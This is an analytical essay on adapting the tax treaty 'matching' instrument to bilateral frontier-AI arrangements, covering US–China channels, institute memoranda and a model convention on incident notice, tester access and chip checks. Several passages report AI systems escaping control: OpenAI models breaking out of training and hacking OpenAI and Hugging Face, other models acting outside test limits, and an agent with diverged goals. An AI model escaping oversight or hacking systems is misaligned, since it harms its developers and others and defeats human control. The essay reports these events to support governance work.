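### Two later tax projects

Governments have also reused the method for a later tax measure, the subject-to-tax rule. The rule is aimed at payments between related companies that the recipient's country taxes at less than 9 percent. The paying country may tax the difference, even if its treaty would otherwise forbid it. For example, if a company pays a royalty of 100 to an affiliate taxed at 4 percent, and the treaty bars the paying country from taxing royalties, that country may now collect 5.

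The OECD opened a separate convention for this rule in October 2023. As with the first instrument, both states have to join and list their treaty, but this convention contains one rule instead of a long menu. The rule favours one side, which usually leads to few matches. To counter this, members of the Inclusive Framework with rates below 9 percent promised in 2021 to accept the rule in their treaties with developing members that asked for it. Even so, only nine jurisdictions signed at the first ceremony, in September 2024, compared with 68 for the first instrument in Paris in 2017.

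The United Nations is negotiating a tax agreement that is closer to the UNCITRAL model. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved terms of reference for a framework convention on tax cooperation, with two protocols to be negotiated alongside it. One covers the taxation of income from services that companies provide across borders, and the other covers tax disputes. Each state that joins the convention can decide separately whether to join each protocol. Negotiations continue, and the Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) describes them as the biggest shake-up of global tax rules in history.

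The protocol on services may run into the same obstacle as the BEPS project. Existing treaties generally bar a country from taxing a foreign company's business profits unless the company has a permanent establishment there, so the drafters will need a rule about whether the protocol or the treaty prevails. Because the protocol is optional, that rule can bind two states only if both have joined, and the countries whose companies sell the most services abroad have the least reason to join.

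### What reuse has required

Investment treaties lack the common template that made tax treaties easy to modify in bulk. Peat and colleagues cite research showing that model texts did much less to standardize investment treaties than tax treaties. Partly for this reason, the UNCITRAL draft has to rely on each state to specify how a protocol would change each of its treaties. Two of the five mismatches also follow from differences in the old treaties.

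A new rule can avoid this problem if it stands on its own. The transparency rules govern how a tribunal conducts a case, so states can add them to almost any investment treaty without identifying which clause they replace. The subject-to-tax rule is similar because it applies on top of whatever limit the treaty already sets. The more a reform alters the old clauses, the more states have to settle about each treaty. A permanent tribunal, for example, would replace the arbitration the treaty provides for.

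The Mauritius Convention has ten parties after eleven years, despite its agreed text, simple mechanism and wide freedom to make exclusions. The tax instrument is far more complicated but has 91. The most likely reason is that joining the tax instrument was a convenient way for governments to meet minimum standards they had already accepted, whereas they had made no comparable commitment on transparency in arbitration. The UNCITRAL draft also relies on voluntary choices, but for more contentious reforms, and a better matching procedure would not by itself give states a reason to choose the same reforms.

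## Which bilateral AI arrangements exist and whether a convention could modify them

There were more than 3,000 bilateral tax treaties for the tax instrument to modify, most of them based on one model. Governments have made far fewer arrangements on AI. Most that concern frontier models are memoranda, joint statements or accounts of what two leaders told each other, and few are treaties that a convention could modify.

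### Treaties and political commitments

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. A political commitment is a promise that governments make without intending to be legally bound. A government that breaks one can expect complaints and perhaps retaliation, but it has not broken international law.

A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, because they set out commitments that both governments had accepted. Calling a document a memorandum of understanding usually signals that the parties do not intend to be bound, and careful drafters add a sentence saying that it creates no legal obligations.

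The table lists the main arrangements as of December 2026. It leaves out many trade agreements and ministerial statements that mention AI only in passing.

| Partners | Date | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Japan | In force January 2020 | Digital trade, including limits on demands for source code | Treaty |
| Chile, New Zealand and Singapore; South Korea joined in 2024 | Signed June 2020 | Digital economy, with a clause on AI governance | Treaty, but the AI clause is only a duty to try |
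| Australia and Singapore | In force December 2020 | Same | Same |
| UK and Singapore | In force June 2022 | Same | Same |
| South Korea and Singapore | In force January 2023 | Same | Same |
| US and UK | April 2024 | Joint testing of advanced models by the two national AI institutes | Political commitment |
| Council of Europe members and others | Opened September 2024 | AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it once it is in force |
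| UK and Singapore | November 2024 | Cooperation between AI institutes | Political commitment |
| Ten founding members of a network of AI institutes | November 2024 | Shared methods for testing models | Political commitment |
| US and China | November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| US and UK | September 2025 | Technology deal covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing | Political commitment |
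| US and Japan; US and South Korea | October 2025 | Technology deals covering AI and other fields | Political commitments |
| Pax Silica, first declaration | December 2025 | Supply chains for chips, minerals and energy | Political commitment |
| US and China | September 2026 | AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Political commitment |
| Pax Silica, San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | Protecting AI technology and infrastructure | Political commitment |
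| US and China | November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Political commitment, with no published text |

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China build most of the world's most capable general-purpose models (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). An arrangement between them could therefore cover more of frontier AI than one between any other two states.

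US and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, after China had reportedly resisted any nuclear talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Little else followed, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, described recent engagement as having produced little but frustration.

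By then both governments had a more practical reason to talk. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The German Marshall Fund article also lists Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and Google's Gemini among the systems that evaluators later found acting outside the limits of their tests. An incident that starts in one country can affect computers in another, and the government there may be unable to tell whether it was an accident or an attack.

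On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

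The summit that followed produced a looser arrangement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records an AI Dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents." The White House gave a similar account, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Neither account includes an obligation to use the channel or a definition of an incident, so a government that discovered an escaped model could keep quiet without breaking the agreement.

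Some press coverage reported an even smaller result. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) said the two sides had agreed only to discuss a notification mechanism, and quoted US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer saying there were "no specific new AI developments." *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also concluded that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. China's official list is better evidence about the channel than Mills's wording, since it commits Beijing to establishing one, and *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed this. Greer and Kelly's group are still right that the meeting produced nothing legally binding.

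The US and Chinese governments use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to CBS News, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Lawyers could easily resolve this difference if both sides wanted a common text, but so far the two governments have published separate accounts.

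The dialogue is also tied to trade. China's commerce ministry listed an "arrangement" for it among ten outcomes of the latest trade talks, alongside tariff cuts and an extension of an earlier trade deal to 10 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*). If the trade truce collapsed, the AI talks might well end too.

The November understanding on military AI has even less substance. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). In longer remarks to CNBC, he said in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but applied the ban on autonomy to "major military actions" (quoted in Faisal,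 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). A drone choosing a single target would fall under the first scope but perhaps not the second.

China's description was more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

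### Memoranda between institutes and technology deals

Several governments have set up national institutes to test advanced AI models. The American and British institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 to develop tests together, and later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A binding treaty would not necessarily have achieved more, because the two institutes wanted to cooperate and the companies gave them access voluntarily.

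In November 2024 the UK and Singapore agreed on similar cooperation, and ten governments launched an international network of such bodies in San Francisco. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The technology memoranda that the US signed in September and October 2025 with the UK, Japan and South Korea are much broader, covering areas such as research, investment and standards, and they give the AI institutes a role. In December 2025 newspapers reported that the US had suspended the UK memorandum because of disagreements over trade. Because it was not a treaty, the UK could object to the suspension but could not challenge its legal basis.

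That flexibility is also why governments like non-binding memoranda. A US president can sign one without asking the Senate, and an institute can drop work that has stopped being useful. A convention that made these promises legally binding would remove flexibility the signatories deliberately chose, so some would probably refuse to join.

### Binding treaties that mention AI

The binding provisions on AI are mostly in digital-economy agreements, which are treaties on matters such as data flows, electronic payments and online trade. The table lists four of these agreements with an AI clause, and Singapore is a party to all of them. The clauses generally commit governments to endeavour to promote ethical governance frameworks for AI and to cooperate on them. A government could breach such a clause by making no effort at all, but the breach would be hard to detect.

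Suppose the UK and Singapore both joined a convention that required them to share the results of tests on dangerous capabilities. Their digital-economy agreement contains a soft duty to cooperate, which is compatible with a firm duty to share results. The later-treaty rule would therefore displace nothing in the agreement, and both would apply.

The 2020 digital trade treaty between the US and Japan forbids either government to demand access to the source code of the other country's software, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of letting the software be sold or used. The treaty makes an exception for specific investigations, inspections and court cases. If a convention required every frontier model to pass an examination, with access to its code, before a company could sell it, Japan could hardly apply that rule to an American model without conflicting with the treaty's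 source code clause, unless the examination counted as an inspection or Japan relied on the treaty's security exception.

If both states joined the convention, the later rule would prevail over the trade clause to the extent of the conflict, and a compatibility clause could remove any doubt about that. If only Japan joined, the US would keep its rights under the trade treaty. Similar clauses appear in other trade agreements, including the one between the US, Mexico and Canada, and the convention's drafters would have to look for them. It is unclear whether a ban on demanding source code protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that largely determine what it can do. The negotiators of the trade clauses were thinking of ordinary software.

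The bilateral treaties that a convention could usefully modify are mainly about trade. They mostly contain provisions that would get in the way of AI rules that do not exist yet, whereas the old tax treaties contained the rules that reformers wanted to improve.

### What a convention could do with a political commitment

The later-treaty rule applies between legal obligations, so if the earlier arrangement is only political, a compatibility clause would have nothing to replace or modify. A convention copied closely from the tax instrument could not cover such an arrangement at all, because a covered agreement has to be a treaty in force. The US and China could not list their AI Dialogue, the incident channel or the Shenzhen understanding, so a literal copy would leave out the two states that build most frontier models.

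A convention could instead create its own duty for each party to tell the other about certain incidents. It would define those incidents and set a time limit, and the duty would apply between two parties whose choices matched, whether or not they had any earlier arrangement. Unlike under the tax instrument, no one would have to find the old clause, notify its number or publish a synthesised text. The drafting would be harder, though, because the convention would have to supply everything that a tax treaty already contained, such as definitions, confidentiality rules and a way of settling disputes.

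Second, political commitments can supply an existing channel for carrying out the new duty. Mills reports that a US official compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Eight years later, they signed an agreement obliging each to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The agreement named the existing hotline as the main means of sending urgent messages.

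The same order could suit AI. Two parties could name the US–China channel, or a link between two institutes, as the route for notices under the convention. If one of them later shut the channel, it would still have to deliver the notice another way. The convention should therefore name a fallback, such as the foreign ministry, since a government can close a political channel overnight.

Schwab's group cites a Chatham House argument that serious global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where there are institutions to build on. If that is right, even weak channels are worth having.

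But a channel for sharing information is of little use to a government that has none to send. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Duties to report serious incidents mostly came from older regimes and applied to deployers and buyers of AI systems, platforms, and firms that regulators already supervised, seldom to model developers. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. A government in that position could promise to share incident reports and test results, then receive very few to pass on. The convention would therefore have to require many states to pass a domestic law first.

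The sample leaves out the US and China, where most of the relevant companies are, so it provides no evidence about what those two governments could share. It does suggest that under many matched duties, the states that host the developers would supply most of the information.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One general treaty on AI already exists, and its drafters treated existing agreements quite differently from how the tax negotiators did. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, Israel, the UK and the US signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, but none of the six had ratified it by the end of 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

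Participation outside Europe was uneven from the start. Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations, according to Schwab's group, five of them Latin American. None were from Africa, South Asia, South-East Asia or mainland East Asia, so China, India, Singapore and South Korea did not take part.

The convention allows only one reservation. A federal state may limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its regions, provided that the central government complies. This is much stricter than the tax instrument, which permits a long list of reservations, but the convention's duties are also much more general. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights and principles such as transparency and accountability. For private companies, a state chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate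 measures", and declares its choice when it joins.

This declaration resembles a notification under the tax instrument, but it is not matched against other parties' declarations, because the convention mainly governs how a state treats people affected by AI within its own jurisdiction. The UK's choice about British companies, for example, would not affect US obligations to the UK.

Under Article 27, if two parties already have a treaty on matters within the convention, or "have otherwise established relations" on them, they may continue those arrangements so long as they do not undermine the convention's object and purpose. The quoted phrase is broad enough to include a working relationship based on a memorandum. Unlike the tax instrument, which was written to override old bilateral terms, this convention lets two states keep theirs. That is sensible for a treaty of broad principles, but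 it does not help anyone who wants to change what two states have agreed.

Its scope also limits its use for frontier AI. The convention excludes national defence, does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research and development until a system is made available. The US–China understanding on military decisions would therefore fall outside the convention even if both states ratified.

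### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Reports of its size differ partly because governments have signed three documents. The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) counts seven signatories of the first Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026, while 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. The EU joined the first declaration in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

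The third document is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. Its ten signatories are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the UK and the US, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also gives the number as ten. *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays the US State Department's list of the same ten.

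The correct number of signatories is ten. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives nine and attributes the figure to the Financial Times. That article appeared on 15 November, a day before the reports that name the signatories, so nine is most likely an early count that missed one government.

Sputnik reports that the signatories intend to protect the goods, software, materials and know-how in AI supply chains, along with ports, communications, energy supplies and the digital platforms that run them. They also plan working groups on AI applications, supply chains and security. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as a "shared understanding" about economic security. Governments normally use such language when they do not intend to create legal duties.

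A convention could not modify the declaration, but the declaration's working groups could be used to carry out matched duties among the ten. Their purpose might be an obstacle. Deccan Chronicle presents the initiative as a response to competition with China, and a body set up to protect technology from China would be poorly suited to a convention that China was supposed to join.

### How many pairs have nothing

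The number of pairs without an arrangement depends on which states count as leading. If a leading state is one that hosts a company training frontier models, only the US and China qualify, and that one pair has an arrangement. Schwab and colleagues judged that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fell below the threshold in California's frontier AI law, which covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

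The ten San Francisco signatories and China form a wider, more informative group of 11 states and 55 pairs. The declaration links 45 of those pairs, and the US and China have their own arrangements. The other nine pairs each consist of China and a signatory other than the US. Singapore and China hold a digital policy dialogue that has covered AI, so at most eight pairs have no arrangement. The number may be lower, since some of the eight may have agreements that attracted little notice, and China also helped to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which, according to Mills, brought together 29 countries in July.

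This count is generous, because a declaration on supply chains does not commit anyone to test a model or report an incident. Six of the 11 states were founding members of the network of AI institutes, which links 15 pairs of these states. The US–China incident channel adds one more pair. That leaves up to 39 of the 55 pairs without an arrangement on testing or incidents, and each includes China, India, Israel, Qatar or the UAE.

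## How a matched frontier-AI convention would work

No published proposal appears to apply the tax instrument's matching to AI, so the convention described here is an illustration. It takes its duties from existing proposals for AI agreements and most of its rules for combining two states' choices from the tax instrument.

The nearest published design is the framework convention, a broad treaty that leaves the details to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, assess one for AI and also describe a hybrid, which puts specific duties in the main treaty where states already agree and leaves contested questions to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this, with detailed rules on transport and a later protocol for liability. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) similarly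 recommends a single framework instrument with annexes for the UN's talks on AI. The hybrid resembles the tax instrument's mix of minimum standards and options, but a protocol generally binds all the states that join it alike, so nobody has to compare two states' choices to work out what they owe each other.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with inspections and hardware controls, comes closer in one respect. It anticipates that its contents will be split among several agreements, and it notes that members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty each settled the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That system also combines a common text with bilateral details, though the agency is a party to every bilateral agreement.

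The illustration contains only duties between pairs of parties, such as letting a partner test a model. Limits on training cannot vary by partner, so they need different treatment.

### Which models the convention covers

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and finds that most set a threshold for the computation used to train a model. The proposed thresholds run from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any threshold would soon be out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. The paper cites one proposal to review the threshold at least once a year and another to revise it as often as every couple of months.

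States could not ratify a new treaty every few months, so the convention would have to let a meeting of its parties change the threshold. The tax instrument's Conference of the Parties is a poor model for this because it meets only if one party asks and a third of the parties support the request, according to the text reprinted by GAZT. An AI convention would need a meeting at least once a year. It would also need one threshold for all parties, since two states with different thresholds could disagree about whether a duty existed between them.

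### Lists, reservations and the matching table

Few pairs of states have binding bilateral agreements on AI, but suppose that some parties to the convention do. As under the tax instrument, the convention would modify an agreement only if both parties to that agreement listed it, and a party could add agreements to its list at any time.

The convention also permits three reservations and no others. A party may refuse chip checks, limit the test results it shares to the level its partner shares, and keep military models away from foreign testers.

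The military reservation is a concession, because few governments would show a military model to foreign testers and many would refuse to join if the convention required it. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, favours covering both civilian and military models. The reservation would not apply to incident notices, because a military model that escapes can damage a partner's computers as easily as a civilian one.

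The depositary could be the UN Secretary-General, who already holds that role for hundreds of treaties. The OECD would be a difficult choice because China is not a member. The depositary's main job would be to publish a matching table showing the result for every pair of parties on every duty.

Such a table would be much simpler than its tax counterpart. Kluwer International Tax Blog's *BEPS MLI artificial intelligence needed* (2017), published two weeks after the tax instrument's signing ceremony, reported an OECD estimate that the first signatories' filings covered more than 1,100 treaties, with more than 40 choices for each. It already used the phrase "agreement by computer matching". The OECD later built a matching database and interactive flowcharts. An AI convention with five duties and 11 parties would have 55 pairs and 275 results, which a clerk could check in an afternoon.

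With so few results, the convention could also make the table binding, unlike the tax database. The depositary could publish each result and give the two states sixty days to object. If neither objected, the entry would settle their obligations to each other.

### A rule for each duty

Each duty in the convention needs its own rule for what happens when two parties' choices differ:

| Duty | Matching rule | If the two parties' choices differ |
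|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | Minimum standard | They cannot differ, because every party accepts it |
| Security of a partner's model weights | Minimum standard, met through the convention's text or an equivalent national rule | Each party meets the standard in its own way |
| Access for a partner's testers | Both parties must opt in | No access |
| Sharing of test results | Each party picks an option | Each shares at its own level, unless one limits itself to the other's |
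| Checks on exported chips | Applies unless one party reserves | No checks |

### Notice of serious incidents

A promise to report incidents means little until governments settle what counts as an incident, how soon to report it, and to whom. The US and China have not published these terms for their new incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Most of the national incident-reporting provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined name a body to report to but omit the trigger, the deadline or both. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, sets a 72-hour deadline, names an authority to notify and provides for fines.

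*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers a trigger that a convention could adopt. It sets out a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Under one of them, three kinds of event qualify even if nobody has yet found any harm: a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals a model's weights; or a developer loses control of a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox.

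The case for acting before harm appears is that nobody can see the whole chain of events. A developer may notice that its weights have been stolen but cannot see what the thief does with them. If governments wait for proof of harm, they miss the period when a warning would help most. Gomez and colleagues found that current laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Under California's frontier AI law, a theft of weights is a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires actual harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Parties with laws like these would have to change them, or their governments might hear of a theft too late to warn anyone.

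The other criteria include the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, near misses, and groups of small incidents with one cause. Gomez and colleagues applied the whole sequence to ten incidents. They found that five needed international coordination, two needed only an alert, and three, including an alleged plot to use ricin, needed no international response. Reasonable officials could disagree about several of these, so a duty that no party can opt out of should include only the three automatic triggers. Even those need careful definitions. For example, one of the two alerts concerned an autonomous agent whose goals had diverged from its operators', which some governments would call a loss of control. The OpenAI models that broke out of their training environment in July 2026 are a clearer case of loss of control.

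A narrow trigger also keeps the number of incident reports low enough for governments to keep reading them. Documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

A company has to tell its own government about an incident before that government can tell a partner, so the two deadlines add up. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers up to five days to report a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). Five days is a long time if someone is copying a model from server to server. The convention could give companies 72 hours and governments another 24, so a partner would hear within four days. The first message could be a few lines long, and a fuller report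 could follow in the format from the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria and lets countries adapt their responses to their own laws.

One reason to make notice compulsory is that a government that has just had an embarrassing accident has a strong reason to keep quiet, so it needs to commit beforehand. The duty would also be a light burden, and it is the one closest to something the US and China have already agreed to do. Governments would still worry about revealing which of their laboratories are weak. The duty could therefore cover what happened, which systems are in danger and how to protect them, but not the method of attack where publishing it would help others copy it.

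### Security of model weights

A government that makes its own developers guard their model weights protects every other country, so it cannot owe that duty to only one partner. A narrower duty can apply between pairs of countries. Companies often run their models in data centres abroad, and the convention could oblige a host country to protect the weights that a partner's developers store on its territory. For example, Japan would have to make data centres in Japan limit who can copy an American model, detect attempts to copy it, and report a theft.

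Scholefield and colleagues go further and propose mandatory audits of developers' information security. The narrower duty belongs in the minimum standard because a thief can steal model weights from whichever host has the weakest security. This resembles treaty shopping, except that a government can't recover stolen weights later the way it can collect unpaid tax.

Countries regulate data centres and companies differently, so each party could either apply the convention's text or name a national rule with the same effect. The Council of Europe's AI convention made a similar allowance for private companies. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* explains that the EU compromised because the US might otherwise have withdrawn from the negotiations.

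The weakness of this approach is that governments tend to judge their own laws favourably. Other governments could review each country, as they do in the tax project, by reading the national rule and asking whether independent auditors had visited the data centres. They should publish only whether the country passed, since a detailed report on its failings would help thieves.

### Access for a partner's testers

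Tester access would let one government's AI institute run its own tests on a model from the other country before release. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national institutes would audit models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The illustration adopts the access from this proposal but not the power to pause.

Both states have to opt in because testers may learn trade secrets and ways to make a model do dangerous things. Access works only if the testing country has skilled staff and the other country can make its companies cooperate. If the duty to give access applied by default, most governments would probably reserve against it, and some that forgot to would owe access they had no legal power to provide.

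A government is also likely to trust some partners far more than others. If opting in meant admitting testers from every party that had also opted in, a cautious government would not opt in. Parties should therefore be able to opt in for named partners only, which the tax instrument allows for a few of its choices. But the matching table would then show everyone whom each government distrusts, and some governments would find that awkward enough to stay out of the duty.

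Access to test a model should not lead to any kind of certificate. The UK's AI institute has said that current tests cannot establish that a system is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a test's prompts can change the results considerably. If a state had to admit a model to its market because a partner had tested it, it would be relying on evidence that the testers don't claim to have.

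### Sharing test results

Two parties can make different choices about sharing information, because the risk falls mainly on the government that sends it. Each party may send full reports, summaries of the findings, only the methods behind its tests, or nothing. This follows Article 5 of the tax instrument, on relief from double taxation.

The modest option already has some support. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. Neither would have to reveal how its own companies' models performed.

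When parties choose differently, one may receive more than it gives. Suppose P sends full reports and Q sends summaries. P might accept this, perhaps because Q has few tests to report, but it might also find it unfair. P can then use the reservation that limits it to its partner's level, so that both send summaries. If Q chose to send nothing, P would send nothing either. The reservation works like the conditional refusal that Ireland filed on company residence.

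Summaries are useful only if both sides read them the same way. Scholefield and colleagues cite the argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering hard biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. A summary therefore has to describe the test as well as the score. *Physical AI* (2026), a study of AI that acts in the physical world, recommends shared formats for safety evidence, with controls on access to sensitive details, rather than identical legal systems. A convention could apply this approach to any frontier model. It should also bar governments from passing a partner's results to a third country without permission, a restriction that governments usually adopt when they share intelligence.

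### Checks on exported chips

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and a few countries control most of the supply. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation regime for these chips that would build on existing export controls. The illustration uses one modest part of this proposal, under which an importing country would let the exporting country check that the chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

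This duty would apply unless one of the two states reserved against it. The tax record, especially Article 10, gives little reason to expect much from such a default. But countries that rejected a tax provision usually lost nothing they already had, while an importer that rejected checks might find it harder to buy chips because the exporter can refuse to sell. Peat and colleagues also argue that a default raises an issue's profile within governments that might otherwise neglect it. A state that wanted to refuse would have to do so deliberately and publicly.

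Some importers would still refuse the checks, fearing that they would be a pretext for spying or that an exporter would abuse its position. They should lose only the chip duty as a result. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the US kept chip export controls out of the talks on that system. A convention that tied incident warnings to chip controls would probably lose the warnings along with the checks.

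### Four states and three duties

Four states, P, Q, R and S, have joined the convention. Before joining, they had four bilateral agreements: P–Q, P–R, P–S and Q–R. P, Q and R list all their agreements, but S does not list P–S. All four accept incident notice, which is mandatory. P, Q and S opt in to tester access for every partner, and R reserves against chip checks.

The example leaves out the other two duties. Weight security would apply wherever notice does, and results sharing has different levels, so a yes or no cannot describe it.

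| Pair | Existing agreement | Who listed it | Incident notice | Tester access | Chip checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P–Q | Yes | Both | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| P–R | Yes | Both | Applies | No: R did not opt in | No: R reserved |
| Q–R | Yes | Both | Applies | No: R did not opt in | No: R reserved |
| P–S | Yes | P only | No | No | No |
| Q–S | No | – | Nothing to modify | Nothing to modify | Nothing to modify |
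| R–S | No | – | Nothing to modify | Nothing to modify | Nothing to modify |

The convention covers three agreements, and three duties could apply to each, so nine changes are possible. Five of them happen, because notice applies to all three agreements while tester access and chip checks apply to one each.

S gains nothing from joining. It accepted every duty on offer, more than R did, but it kept its only agreement off the list, and it has no agreement with Q or R. Three of the four states, including S, opted in to tester access, so three of the six pairs were willing to exchange testers. Only one pair does, because S has no listed agreement with either of the other two willing states.

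### Duties where no agreement exists

The convention could do more if it created duties as well as modifying agreements. Negotiators could either apply the duties between parties that have no agreement, while still leaving alone any agreement that one side failed to list, or apply them between all parties and use the lists only to decide how the new duties fit with old clauses.

| What the convention does | Pairs it reaches | Incident notice | Tester access | Chip checks | Total |
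|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifies listed agreements only | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 9 |
| Also creates duties where no agreement exists | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 of 15 |
| Applies between all parties | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 of 18 |

Under the middle version, S would oddly have to warn Q and R about a stolen model but not P, the only state with which it has an agreement. A government could exploit this by signing an empty agreement with a partner it wanted to avoid and then leaving that agreement off the list.

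Applying the duties between all parties removes that loophole, but S might have had a serious reason to leave P–S off the list, and it might refuse to join at all. P, Q and R would then still get the same five changes as under the narrowest version, so the wider rule would leave them no worse off. In a larger group the wider rule could achieve less than the narrowest one, because a state that stayed out over one partner would also take on no duties under the convention toward the others. A compromise would let a party exclude a named partner from the optional duties but not from incident notice or weight security.

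The choice matters more for real governments than it does in the example, because few pairs of governments have a binding agreement on AI. A convention that could only modify existing agreements would have very little to modify.

### The case for the design

The best argument for matching is that states could join without accepting every term. Villalobos and Maas observe that current politics may allow substantive agreements only among small groups of like-minded states, if at all. A single matched convention could include both these groups and their rivals. In the example, R refuses both optional duties but still has to warn P and Q if it loses control of a model. If the convention had been all or nothing, R would probably have stayed out, leaving P and Q without that promise. Anthea Roberts made a similar point about investment treaties in a presentation to UNCITRAL. In *UNCITRAL and ISDS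 Reforms*, she recommends the BEPS project as a model because it combined guidelines with a binding treaty, and minimum standards with options.

Villalobos and Maas also report an argument that counts against the design. Timothy Meyer, an international lawyer, values framework conventions partly because they limit a state's freedom to choose whom it negotiates with on each issue, which assures every member a place in later talks. Matching would give powerful states back some of that freedom. A country with leading AI companies could grant tester access to a few friendly countries and ignore everyone else. The regular meeting of the parties would give the other countries a say over thresholds and definitions, but no way to get access.

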